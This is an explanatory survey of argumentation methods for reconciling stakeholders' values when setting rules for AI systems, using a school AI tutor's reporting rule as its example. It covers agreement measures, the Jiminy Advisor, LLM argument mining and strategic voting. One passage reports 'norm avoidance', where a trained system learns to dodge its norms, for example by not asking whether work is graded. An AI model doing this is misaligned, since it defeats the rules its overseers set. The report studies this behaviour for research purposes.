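The method starts with a *topic*, the set of arguments on which agreement matters. The similarity between two positions is the share of the topic's arguments that both include or both leave out. A person's *degree of satisfaction* with a decision is its similarity to that person's extension, or to the closest one if they have several. The method defines three *degrees of agreement* for the group. Minimal agreement is the highest satisfaction that any decision can give the least satisfied person. Mean and median agreement are the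 highest average and the highest median satisfaction that any decision can achieve.

One of their examples has the right structure for the tutor, with the addition of one argument:

- D: the supplier could add the conversation text to the reports later.

D attacks E (the report is only a flag), E attacks P, and S and P attack each other. Let S promote honesty, P privacy, E restraint and D caution. The teacher ranks honesty above privacy, the parent ranks privacy above honesty, and the pupil ranks restraint above caution. They have no other preferences. The topic is {S, P, E, D}, which leaves out R for now.

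| | Own extension | Satisfaction with the decision {S, D} |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | {S, D} | 1 |
| Parent | {P, D} | 1/2 |
| Pupil | {S, E, D} | 3/4 |

The parent agrees with the decision on E and D but not on S and P, which gives a satisfaction of 2/4. The pupil disagrees only on E, which gives 3/4. So the decision {S, D} has a lowest satisfaction of 1/2 and a mean and median of 3/4. No other decision improves any of these figures. The lowest satisfaction can't exceed 1/2 because the parent and the pupil differ on three of the four arguments, so any decision must differ from one of them on at least two.

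The choice of topic can greatly change the measured level of agreement, even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose we restore R, with P attacking it, and make it the whole topic. The teacher and the pupil accept R and the parent rejects it, so minimal agreement is 0, mean agreement is 2/3 and median agreement is 1. A school that reported only the median could announce full agreement on a rule that one of the three people opposes.

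Kampik and Nieves also measure the *impact* of a value by removing it from everyone's ranking and recalculating agreement. Without privacy, the teacher and the parent could each accept either S or P. For the original topic, minimal agreement rises from 1/2 to 3/4, mean agreement from 3/4 to 11/12 and median agreement from 3/4 to 1. The school would learn that it could usefully discuss the ranking of privacy at its next meeting.

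One of their theorems is wrong for larger groups. It states that minimal agreement on a topic of m arguments is never below ⌊m/2⌋/m, which is one half when m is even. This is true for two people, who can meet halfway. But suppose four people each take a different combination of sides in the earlier map's two separate disputes, S against P and T against M. Every possible decision on the topic {S, T} is then the exact opposite of somebody's position, so minimal agreement is 0. The same example disproves their limit on how far minimal agreement can fall when new arguments arrive.

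Kampik and Nieves implemented the measures in Java and tried them on randomly generated debates among three simulated participants. New arguments changed median agreement least and minimal agreement most, especially when the topic grew as well. Removing one value usually changed agreement by at most a tenth of the greatest possible change. We can learn little about real stakeholders from these results, and Kampik and Nieves call the existing applications of value-based argumentation somewhat academic. The measures are also better for diagnosis than for making decisions. They are computed over every subset of the topic, so the highest-scoring decision may contain arguments that attack each other.

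### From ranked values to norms

An AI system has to act even when the people it serves rank values differently. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell them and call the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system supply norms, each labelled with values such as autonomy or legality. The resulting argument map has two preferred extensions, which are maximal sets of arguments that are consistent and defend themselves against attack. The home calls the police in only one of them.

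A ranking of the values breaks the tie. Under one of the two methods they consider, one set of values beats another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value at least as important, and the reverse is not true. A set that contains the top value therefore beats one that lacks it, however many other values the second set contains. Their ranking puts legality first, so the house calls the police. They assume the ranking is given, expect certification authorities to provide one, and list how to choose it as a challenge for future research.

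Their later design has no such ranking. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, point out that stakeholders may never agree on one order of values, or on one order of stakeholders. Their advisor, named after Pinocchio's cricket, is a component that tells an autonomous system what it ought to do. It contains an "avatar" for each stakeholder, and each avatar is a list of norms of three types. For the tutor, they might be:

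- *Constitutive*: a take-home test counts as graded work.
- *Regulative*: if a pupil asks for graded work, the tutor must tell the teacher.
- *Permissive*: if the pupil is in distress, the tutor may keep quiet.

The advisor starts from observed facts, such as a pupil's request for help with a take-home test. It applies the constitutive norms, repeatedly if necessary, to derive *institutional facts*, for example that the request concerns graded work. It then applies the regulative norms once to derive obligations and the permissive norms once to derive permissions. It derives nothing further from an obligation, because the obligation may not have been met. For example, a company that has a duty to register may not have registered.

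An argument is a chain of norms that leads from observed facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is listed as a contrary of any step in the other's chain. Some arguments outrank others. Observed facts outrank institutional facts, and both outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, because they are meant to make exceptions. When an argument attacks a higher-ranking one, the higher-ranking one defeats it instead. Obligations all have the same rank, so an attack by one obligation on another succeeds. If different extensions contain contrary obligations, there is a *moral dilemma*.

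### The smart speaker that hears a threat

Liao and colleagues analyze a smart speaker that collects its users' data and picks up signs of a critical danger to society. The speaker's manufacturer is registered in Norway.

| Stakeholder | If | Then | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | it must comply with the law | Law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business in Norway | it must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | GDPR |
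| Household | the speaker collects user data | it must protect users' privacy | Privacy |
| Household | the speaker finds a threat | it must report the threat | Report |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | it must collect data without users' permission | Collect |
| Manufacturer | the manufacturer is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business there | (institutional fact) |

The advisor first considers each stakeholder separately. The household's two obligations, Privacy and Report, clash, and Privacy defeats Report on the paper's list of contraries, so the household recommends Privacy. The legal system recommends Law, and the manufacturer recommends Collect. Each recommendation conflicts with the other two, which creates a dilemma. The advisor has three ways to resolve it, which it tries in order.

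1. *Relate the stakeholders' arguments to one another.* This adds attacks. On the combined map, Privacy and Law attack each other, as do Privacy and Collect, and Collect attacks Law. The preferred extensions are {Collect, Report} and {Privacy}, leaving out the institutional fact, which belongs to both. Law has dropped out, but the speaker still has two incompatible options.
2. *Pool the stakeholders' norms.* This adds arguments that no stakeholder could have built alone. The manufacturer's own norm establishes that it does business in Norway, which triggers the legal duty to comply with the GDPR. GDPR and Collect attack each other. There are now three preferred extensions, {Law, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} and {Privacy, GDPR}, so pooling has made the dilemma worse.
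3. *Apply rules about whose view prevails.* This revises the attacks. The advisor has three priority rules of its own. If the speaker collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer. If it finds a threat, the law prevails over the household. If there is no threat, the household prevails over the law. The first two rules apply here. They delete Privacy's attack on Law and Collect's attacks on Law and GDPR, and they add an attack by Law on Collect.

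Nothing attacks Law any more, so it is in. Privacy and Collect are out, and GDPR and Report are in. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. It does not protect the household's privacy, and it does not collect data without permission.

Pooling the stakeholders' norms can sometimes resolve the dilemma without anyone having to rank the stakeholders. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm but permits companies that do business in Norway not to protect privacy. This permission outranks and defeats both Privacy and Collect, which leaves Law and Report.

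The advisor explains the decision in the original example by tracing the map backwards. Report is in because its only attacker, Privacy, is out. Privacy is out because Law defeats it, and Privacy's counterattack fails because the law prevails over the household when there is a threat. The advisor can explain rejected options in the same way, so a householder can ask why the speaker did not protect their privacy instead.

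This explanation is easy to misunderstand. A householder who hears that the law took priority will probably conclude that the law required the report, but none of the legal norms in the example mentions reporting. The duty to report came from the household, which held that privacy overrides it. When Law removed Privacy, that duty applied again. The list of contraries is also questionable, because it treats obeying the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, even though one of the laws protects personal data.

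### Who decides whose view prevails?

Liao and colleagues assume that the priority rules are given and say only that their source depends on the field of application. In the example, the first two steps change the list of options but do not choose between them. Whether the speaker reports its owners depends on a single priority rule that none of the three stakeholders wrote. If we reverse that rule, so that the household prevails over the law when there is a threat, Privacy has no successful attacker and defeats both Law and Report. The speaker then protects privacy, complies with the GDPR and reports nothing.

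The priority rules in the last step bring back the contest over power that argument was supposed to replace. But they have some advantages over an ordinary power struggle. They apply only if the first two steps fail, and everyone can read them. They also depend on context, so the household wins in ordinary cases and the law wins in emergencies. People may find it easier to agree on such rules before they know which side they will be on.

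A safeguard also guards against stakeholders who try to give themselves priority. A priority takes effect only if the description of the situation that triggers it survives on a map without obligations or permissions, so a stakeholder can't gain priority through a description that another stakeholder successfully disputes. However, the safeguard does nothing if nobody disputes the description. Liao and colleagues treat the threat as an observed fact to keep the example short, but they note that people can debate whether something legally counts as a threat. If only the manufacturer defines "threat", it controls when the household's view is overruled.

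The school would also need priority rules, perhaps that the law prevails on child safety and the teacher on grading. It could choose them by vote, though voting can produce cycles, or ask an outside body such as an education regulator to choose them. Either way, it should publish them alongside the norms. When a priority rule overrides a parent's objection, the explanation should make clear that the objection has not been answered.

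### When stakeholders use different words

All the avatars must share one formal language and one list of contraries. In the smart speaker example, pooling produces the GDPR argument only because the manufacturer and the legal system use the same term for doing business in Norway. If the manufacturer had written "trading in Norway", the two norms would not have connected.

Missing contraries are more dangerous because they can make stakeholders who don't share a vocabulary appear to agree completely. Suppose the parent's norm forbids "disclosing what a child writes" and the teacher's norm requires "flagging misconduct". If nobody lists these as contraries, the advisor finds no dilemma and recommends every obligation that appears in at least one extension, so it would tell the tutor to follow both norms.

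Somebody has to translate what the stakeholders say into common terms, and the translator may have as much influence as the author of the priority rules. The school should show each stakeholder the translated norms and ask, one pair at a time, whether they conflict. Thirty obligations make 435 pairs, so checking them all is tedious but possible.

### Deciding at run time or in advance

The advisor needs norms that apply to a situation, so it can handle only situations that the stakeholders have foreseen. Resolving the dilemmas before anyone uses the system therefore seems simpler. In a short conference version, also titled *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply that stakeholders can change during a system's lifetime. An advisor that runs while the system is in use lets the operator add or remove stakeholders and trace which of them supported each decision.

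This is a good reason to keep the norms on file and recalculate when they change, but a weaker reason to calculate every decision live. The smart speaker example has four observed facts, each true or false, so the developer could run the advisor on all 16 possible situations and show the stakeholders the results. With 20 facts there would be more than a million situations, too many for anyone to read, but people could still check a sample. Checking in advance would let parents object before the tutor reports a child, whereas with a live advisor they may find out what the rules imply only afterwards.

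Live decisions also have limited time, and each step can add many candidate extensions. Liao and colleagues therefore suggest that self-driving cars and other time-critical systems work through the steps until a deadline, though the recommendation might then depend on the computer's speed. For sensitive applications, they suggest that stakeholders could agree to stop at the first step that resolves the dilemma, which avoids priority rules where possible.

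The priority rules leave some dilemmas unresolved. The advisor can then let the system choose freely or fall back on defaults written in advance. If it uses defaults, the answers to the hardest questions still come from a fixed specification. The school would probably do best to use the advisor while drafting the specification, publish what the advisor recommends for typical cases, and run it again whenever a stakeholder or a norm changes.

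The evidence for the advisor consists mostly of worked examples and proofs. The 2023 paper does not test the design on users or on a working device, and according to the conference version, the shortcomings of any such method are still difficult to evaluate. Alcaraz (2026) later adapted the advisor to supervise a simulated taxi that learns by trial and error, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis supervised by van der Torre, one of the advisor's inventors. The taxi's supervisor uses stakeholders' arguments to work out whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding, applies in the current situation. It then turns any violation into a signal from which the taxi learns. The stakeholders' arguments therefore shape the system's behaviour during training, which is a third option besides live decisions and a fixed text.

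Alcaraz lists several weaknesses of the original design. It takes a lot of computation and cannot handle uncertainty about an action's consequences. It stores models of the stakeholders that may reveal sensitive information about them. It also requires stakeholders to make all their knowledge explicit, which might discourage them from taking part. For example, a household may not want to write down the circumstances in which it would accept being reported to the police.

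Training also introduces a problem that Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. A system can learn to get around its norms, for instance by bringing about the exception that makes a norm stop applying. If the tutor only has to report requests it knows are for graded work, it might learn not to ask whether the work is graded.

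## Who writes the argument map, and can language models do it?

Every method so far starts from arguments and arrows that somebody has written down, but stakeholders write paragraphs. When the school asks about the reporting rule R, a parent might reply, "I'm glad teachers will catch cheating, but my daughter asks the tutor things she would never ask in class. And what happens when it gets one wrong?" To put this reply on the map, somebody must decide that catching cheating is the same point as G (reports help the teacher grade fairly), that the remark about the daughter is the privacy objection P, and that the closing question is the objection M (the tutor will make mistakes). Any of these decisions can change the outcome.

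### Four possible authors

| Who draws the map | Cost | Likely bias | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator | A few hours for a small map | One person's reading settles everything | Dozens of arguments |
| The participants | Their own time, plus some training | People draw the arrows that occur to them or help their side | Many people, few arrows each |
| Trained annotators | Highest, with two or more people per pair | They follow their guidelines but may not know the community | Hundreds of pairs |
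| A language model | Lowest | The same mistake can recur across the whole map | Many thousands of pairs |

Nobody seems to have compared the costs of these options, so the cost entries are rough estimates. The main expense is checking how the arguments relate, because n arguments form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The eight comments on Canadian electoral reform make 28 pairs, which researchers could link by hand. The 275 public statements that survived moderation in Anthropic's exercise would make 37,675 pairs. If two annotators each spent a minute on every pair, the job would take more than 1,250 hours.

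Annotators can also disagree, even when they know the subject well. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) had three experts in EU politics classify 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as attack, support or neither. Two experts judged each pair, and the third settled any disagreement. The first two judgements matched for 76.6% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

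### One argument more or less

Leaving out an argument can reverse the verdict on R. In the map of R, P and the advance notice S, only S counters P, so if the author overlooks S, the tutor no longer reports.

Merging two arguments can do the same. Suppose S and L (the school is entitled to check graded work) both attack P. A pupil then adds C (pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor), which attacks S. C defeats S, but L still defeats P, so R stands. A moderator might instead combine S and L into one reply, "the school is entitled to check, and it tells pupils in advance". C then defeats the combined reply, and because nothing else attacks P, R falls. A sensible rule is to keep two points separate if somebody could answer one without answering the other.

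Writing the same argument twice does no harm on a map that contains only attacks, provided the copy has all the same arrows, but it matters on a map with numbers. In the earlier example, R started at 0.5, with G supporting it at 0.8 and P and M attacking it at 0.6 and 0.3. When an argument is duplicated, the two formulas for calculating strength give the following results.

| Change to the map | R under DF-QuAD | R under quadratic energy |
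|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.495 |
| P appears twice, in different words | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| G appears twice, in different words | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| P and M merged into one objection at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| G left out | 0.14 | 0.28 |

If the school adopts rules that score above 0.5, each of these changes reverses the verdict under one formula or the other, even though nobody has changed their mind. All of them can happen by accident, without anyone trying to frame the map.

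Duplicate arguments are a practical problem for systems that build maps automatically. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has several language models discuss a question, then turns the discussion into a map that gives each argument a numerical strength. Near-duplicates often pushed these strengths towards their limits, so the system compares each new argument with those already on the map and discards any that are too similar. This is reasonable when models repeat themselves, but in a consultation it could delete a real objection, because "pupils can refuse" and "pupils cannot refuse" have almost the same wording.

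### From paragraphs to arrows

*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments from text. In the usual sequence, described in *ArgBench* (2026), a system picks out the passages that work as arguments, labels their types, decides which are related, and classifies each relation, for example as support or attack. Mapping a consultation also requires merging duplicates and, if it uses gradual semantics, assigning base scores. Researchers have tried parts of this process on public debate. According to *Guided Sensemaking* (2026), language models have turned meeting transcripts into argument maps for the discussion platform BCause, and Polis comments into an argument tree.

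#### Finding and merging

Finding the passages can be difficult. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that its system's results improved substantially when human annotators supplied the correct passages, which makes this step the system's main bottleneck. Other systems do better at this step, including a specially trained tagger with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean that it missed nothing and added nothing.

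People agree fairly well on whether a sentence makes a claim, but less well on what it claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators of scientific papers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence was a claim, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was about 0.65 for the things the claim was about and 0.46 for the relation it asserted between them.

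*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a paper on citizen consultations, describes merging opinions through key point analysis, which condenses them into their most prominent points. Prominence is a poor test of what belongs in an argument map, because one person's unanswered objection can defeat a popular rule. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method called HyEnA, which instead guides human annotators through the opinions one at a time and then helps to combine their results. The same paper notes that automated methods often struggle to tell whether two arguments express the same view, and that relying on limited training data can leave out minority opinions.

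#### Attack, support or neither

Pietroń and colleagues tested language models on two large datasets. UKP contains online sentences about eight controversial topics, such as school uniforms and nuclear energy. Annotators labelled each sentence as for, against or not an argument, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.72. Args.me comes from debate websites and has only two labels, for and against. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, was right 78.0% of the time on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. Part of the gap must come from UKP's third label, since deciding whether something is an argument at all is often the hard part of the task.

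Asking the models the same question in several wordings and taking the most common answer typically raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, which also shows that their answers depended on the wording. The models had particular trouble with implicit criticism, such as the parent's closing question about what happens when the tutor "gets one wrong".

These tests measure only whether a model can tell if an argument is for or against a fixed topic, so they don't cover the arrows between reasons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model that Cunningham and colleagues tested on the parliamentary pairs, at 74%. A small model that other researchers had trained on eight existing collections scored 21%, worse than picking one of the three labels at random. Good results on familiar data may therefore not carry over to a new consultation.

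The model's 74% is not directly comparable with the experts' 76.6%, because the model was matched against the final, settled labels while the experts were matched against each other. Newer, stronger models would probably score higher, but the experts disagree so often that there may not be much room for improvement.

The five original tutor arguments make ten pairs. A model that was right 74% of the time, with independent errors, would have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. The effect of an error depends on which pair the model gets wrong. If it missed S's attack on P, the result would be the same, because L and E also defeat P. But if it misread L as an attack on R, no argument would counter that attack and the school would drop the rule.

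#### Scores and queries

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, March 2026) connects all these steps to formal reasoning. Its system tags the arguments in a debate, extracts the speakers and topics, links and scores the arguments, and computes their final strengths. It stores the results in a database, where a user can search for, say, left-wing arguments on climate that right-wing parties attacked. A school could use such a database to list every objection from parents that no teacher has answered.

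Most systems get base scores by asking a language model for a number. The answers tend to bunch together, so Alfano and colleagues adjust them by how predictable the argument's wording is. Let μ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the argument's words, based on the text before them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the debate. If τₚ is the number the model gave when asked, the base score is

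τ = τₚ · (1 + μ − average μ),

cut off at 0 and 1. In their example, a debate about a carbon tax, the statement that revenue can go into renewable energy rises from 0.8 to 1. A plea not to ignore economic reality for the people of Birmingham falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

This spreads the scores out, but it is questionable whether it improves them. An argument can be predictable because everybody repeats it. A point that only one pupil has thought of would tend to lose strength because it is unusual, even though consultations are held largely to find such points.

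The system also takes the strength of each link from the model's probabilities. It accepts an attack or a support if the model gives that label a probability p above one half, and sets the link's strength to 2p − 1. Alfano and colleagues tried this on ten short debates they had written themselves, with about ten arguments each. They had no human labels for the links, so they counted how often the system had speakers attacking their own arguments or supporting an opponent's. Compared with plain prompting, self-attacks fell from 17.8% to 7.2% of all attacks, and supports for an opponent fell from 14.9% to 1.1% of all supports.

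But sensible people concede points. The parent in the opening example supports the teacher's reason but opposes the rule. The model's input includes who made each argument, so a model could do well on this test by treating people as always agreeing with themselves and never with the other side.

### What machine summaries leave out

Mapping a language model's summary of a consultation may seem easier than mapping the full consultation, but it can give different results. Cunningham and colleagues compared maps of parliamentary debates with maps of their machine-written summaries. Each paragraph of a proposed resolution started with a strength of 0.5, the speeches supplied attacks and supports, and DF-QuAD calculated the final strengths. Depending on the summary, only 19% to 53% of the paragraphs stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the map of the full debate.

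In one case, a paragraph about continuing a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate but 0.89 in a summary by the smaller of two Claude models. That summary kept three arguments for the paragraph and only one against, so a reader would have thought there was a consensus on a contested paragraph. The larger model's summary kept more of the opposing arguments, and the paragraph's strength there was 0.54. Standard measures of summary quality, which compare wording or meaning, barely reflected the difference.

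The exact percentages call for some caution because many paragraphs started almost exactly at 0.5, where a tiny change counts as switching sides. The maps also came from a model with 68% accuracy on the expert-labelled pairs, and that model classified a remark that isolation is not an option as support for the regulation programme. But several paragraphs jumped from about 0.5 to 0.9, which is too large a change to dismiss as rounding. A school should extract its map from what people wrote rather than from a summary.

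### Models that argue with themselves

*Argumentative language models* write their own arguments rather than mining them from people. Given a claim, the model generates one argument for it and one against it, and may then do the same for each of those arguments, which produces a tree. The model also gives every argument a base score. A gradual semantics then computes the strength of the claim, which counts as true if its strength is at least 0.5.

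Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, combine trees from several models:

1. Each of three small models writes up to three arguments about the claim, and optionally up to three more about each of those.
2. The system joins the trees at the claim, either keeping every argument or merging those whose meanings are similar enough.
3. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, scores each argument for relevance, accuracy and clarity.
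4. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim.

They tested this on 500 claims from each of three collections, half of them true.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

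Merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, while letting the fourth model score the claim raised it by about 13 points. So most of the accuracy comes from that model's initial score, which the arguments then improve slightly or, in medicine, make worse. This is acceptable for checking facts, but for the rule R, a language model would be setting the starting score for whether schools should report pupils. A consultation should instead start R at a neutral score, or at one based on votes.

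*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) moved closer to real people's views by having the model argue from each speaker's transcript. The model receives the whole debate, one speaker's identity and that speaker's words, and writes an argument for or against a predicted outcome. In a second round, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument for each speaker, aimed at arguments from the first round. It then scores the arguments and the links between them separately.

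The method was tested on 2,186 cases, where it predicted outcomes such as who won a debate, whether a reply changed somebody's mind and whether a petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% when the same model answered directly and about 65% for an argumentative model that was not based on the speakers. Counting the speakers' arguments on each side gave 71.8%, so the content of the arguments helped. But when the predicted outcome started at 0.5 instead of at another model's estimate, accuracy fell to 74.8%, only 0.4 percentage points above answering directly.

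Nobody asked the speakers whether they recognised their arguments in the map. The model may add reasons that a speaker never gave. A method can also predict who wins and still misrepresent why people took part.

### What people said and what they might say

An argument map of what stakeholders said can look identical to a map of a language model's guesses about what they might say. Once participants have confirmed the map of their statements, it is evidence of the reasons they gave, but not of how common those reasons are among people who didn't take part. The model's map lists possible reasons without showing that anyone holds them.

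Language models can estimate public opinion about as accurately as a small survey. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models to estimate survey results and measured how many randomly chosen respondents would give an equally accurate estimate. The models matched samples of 6 to 23 people on older surveys and 7 to 49 on polls taken after their training. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about ten percentage points. The best model matched only 13 to 17 people on surveys of populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America.

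Using more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 people, and the best one alone was worth 23. When that model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Merging argument trees from several models, as MArgE does, would probably not correct a shared misunderstanding of what parents want. Showing a model some real survey results helps much more. On a set of weekly polls, the best model alone was worth about 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised that to 33, while showing it the real results for half of the survey's questions raised it to about 50.

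Asking a model to play individual citizens does not reliably improve on this. Bang and colleagues simulated a panel of sixteen personas, which did not consistently beat a direct estimate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave six models detailed Korean personas and compared their answers with national surveys. The average gap was 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. With the paper's main model, the personas were also too alike. Two personas from the same demographic group picked the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

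The personas' discussions looked convincing, as they replied to one another and many changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same result even when their members could not see what anyone else had said. Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 citizens' panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using the records of actual respondents. The real panel's support for finishing them barely moved during its discussions and ended at 59%. The simulated debates ended with a majority for stopping in all six models.

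Jang and colleagues suggest using such discussions to draw out arguments rather than to predict opinion, because the personas produced varied reasons on both sides. They could not test this, because surveys record people's opinions but not their arguments. Drawing out arguments is still the safer use. If a model suggests C, that pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor, the school can show C to pupils, but should add it to the map only if at least one of them adopts it, however plausible it sounds.

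*Justice After Identity* (2026) gives another reason to involve the people themselves. It argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so they must be able to correct a model's account of their views and contest how much weight it gives those views. Even if a model guessed the parent's views accurately, the parent would still not have a say.

### Draft, correct, recompute

The evidence supports using a language model to draft the map and people to correct it. A school could do this in four steps, though researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

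1. **Extract the arguments and links from people's own words.** Each argument should keep the sentence it came from and the name or code of its author. This is the best-tested step, but mostly on debate websites and in parliaments. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) still describes argument mining as a problem without a robust solution.
2. **Return the draft to each participant.** The parent can confirm that the question about mistakes was an objection, and that the remark about cheating was a concession. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that language models can also reconstruct assumptions that a text leaves unstated, and describes a shared map on which users stay in control. Such additions need the participant's explicit consent. Correction by stakeholders who are writing rules for an AI system appears to be untested.
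3. **Record disputed links as disputed.** The experts' disagreements show that many links have no single correct label, so a majority label would hide real differences of opinion. The merging methods described earlier can treat an attack as unknown, but nobody seems to have tried this on a mined map.
4. **Recompute the result with and without each disputed link.** The software for this exists. In *Glassbox* (2026), a user can add or remove an argument or change its score, and the map updates at once. Jin and colleagues remove one link at a time to find the ones on which a decision depends, but leave it to future work to test whether this helps people understand the decision.

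The last step can save participants a lot of checking. In the map where S and L attack P, C attacks S, and P attacks R, the school can leave open any dispute over whether S answers P, because C has already defeated S. The verdict on R depends on whether L answers P, so the school should spend its meeting on that question if people dispute it.

Using a language model may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A map based only on the views of people who don't mind AI facilitation would miss some of the strongest objections to an AI tutor.

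A fluent draft could also lead people to approve arguments they would not have made themselves. The school could easily test this by giving half the parents a machine-drafted map of their comments and the other half a blank page, and comparing the objections each group submits.

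## Can participants manipulate the outcome?

A company that sells AI tutors may want the reporting rule R as a selling point, and a parent may want it removed whatever the arguments are. Under many of the methods described so far, both can gain by submitting a map or ballot that misrepresents their views. A method is *strategy-proof* if no participant can ever gain this way, whatever the others submit.

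### The benchmark from voting

In the earlier poll of parents, the Borda count gave N (refuse all help) 140 points per hundred parents and R 120, although 60% ranked R first. If 21 of R's supporters pretend to like N least, N drops to 119 and R wins.

Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no way of counting votes prevents such manipulation in general. Suppose a voting rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, always produces a single winner, and lets each of at least three options win for some set of ballots. Then either the rule is a dictatorship or there is some election in which a voter gains by lying about their preferences.

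The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and majority voting is then strategy-proof. A yes-or-no majority vote on the rule is therefore strategy-proof, but most argument-based methods are not.

### Honest about the arrows, dishonest about the rule

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List studied groups that vote on connected questions. They showed that if participants may submit any consistent and complete set of opinions, a rule for combining their votes offers no opportunity for manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence stops a false answer to one question from affecting the group's answer to another. Monotonicity ensures that a false "no" never helps to produce a "yes".

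This guarantees honesty only among people who want the group's answers to match their own on each question. More precisely, they must like result A at least as much as result B whenever A matches their opinions on every question where B does. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that CO₂ emissions cause global warming but doesn't want the group to say so, because that would lead to higher taxes.

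Quota rules, which keep an attack if enough people submit it, are independent and monotonic. They are therefore strategy-proof for people who care about which attacks are kept. But most stakeholders care about whether the tutor reports, which they don't vote on directly. The semantics derives that answer from the attacks that are kept, so the strategy-proofness result doesn't cover these stakeholders.

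Earlier, a majority vote rejected R although the teacher, the parent and the pupil all accepted it. The vote kept the privacy objection, P→R, and dropped their replies, L→P, E→P and S→P, which had one supporter each. Now suppose the parent, whose own reply was E→P, also submits the pupil's reply, S→P, without believing it. S→P then has two supporters, so the vote keeps it, and it defeats P. R therefore passes.

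The new result differs from the parent's own map by more arrows than the result of honest reporting did. The earlier result left out only E→P, whereas the new one also contains an attack that the parent thinks is wrong. A parent who wanted the closest match in arrows would have told the truth, as the theorem predicts.

None of the three would object to this lie, since they all wanted R, but it makes the record inaccurate. On the merged map, R now depends on the advance notice, which only the pupil finds convincing. If the supplier later adds the conversation text to the reports, the parent's real reason for accepting R will no longer hold, and the map won't show that.

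The same trick can also defeat a majority. Suppose the teacher submits P→R and S→P. The pupil submits both of these, plus C→S (pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor) and L→P, so the teacher and pupil both accept R. The parent submits only P→R and rejects R. If everyone votes honestly, the majority keeps P→R and S→P, and R is accepted. But if the parent also submits C→S, while privately thinking that pupils can refuse, C→S has two votes and is kept too. C then defeats S, and no other attack on P has a majority, so R is rejected although two of the three people accept it.

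Strategic voters also undo the benefit of voting on reasons. Honest votes on the two conditions for R, that reports help fair grading and that they respect privacy, led the group to a rule that the parent and the pupil opposed. If those two care only about the final decision, neither can lose by answering "no" to both questions. When both do so, each condition gets one vote out of three and R fails, as it does in a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove that whenever people care only about the conclusion, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion have equilibria that produce the same decision. But the vote on premises leaves a false record, in which a majority denies that reports help fair grading although two of the three think they do.

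Voting on premises is strategy-proof for people who care only about which reasons the group accepts, meaning they gain nothing by misreporting their views. Dietrich and List treat people's motives as an empirical question. Parents voting on a rule about their own child probably care more about the outcome than the reasons, so this guarantee may not apply to them.

They also prove an impossibility theorem for closely connected questions, such as two conditions and a conclusion that depends on both. A rule for such questions must be a dictatorship if it accepts all consistent and complete opinions, always produces consistent and complete answers, can give either answer to every question, and offers no opportunity for manipulation. The theorem does not apply to votes on attacks, because every combination of arrows is a possible map and so none is inconsistent. The problem returns when a semantics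 is used to draw conclusions from the arrows.

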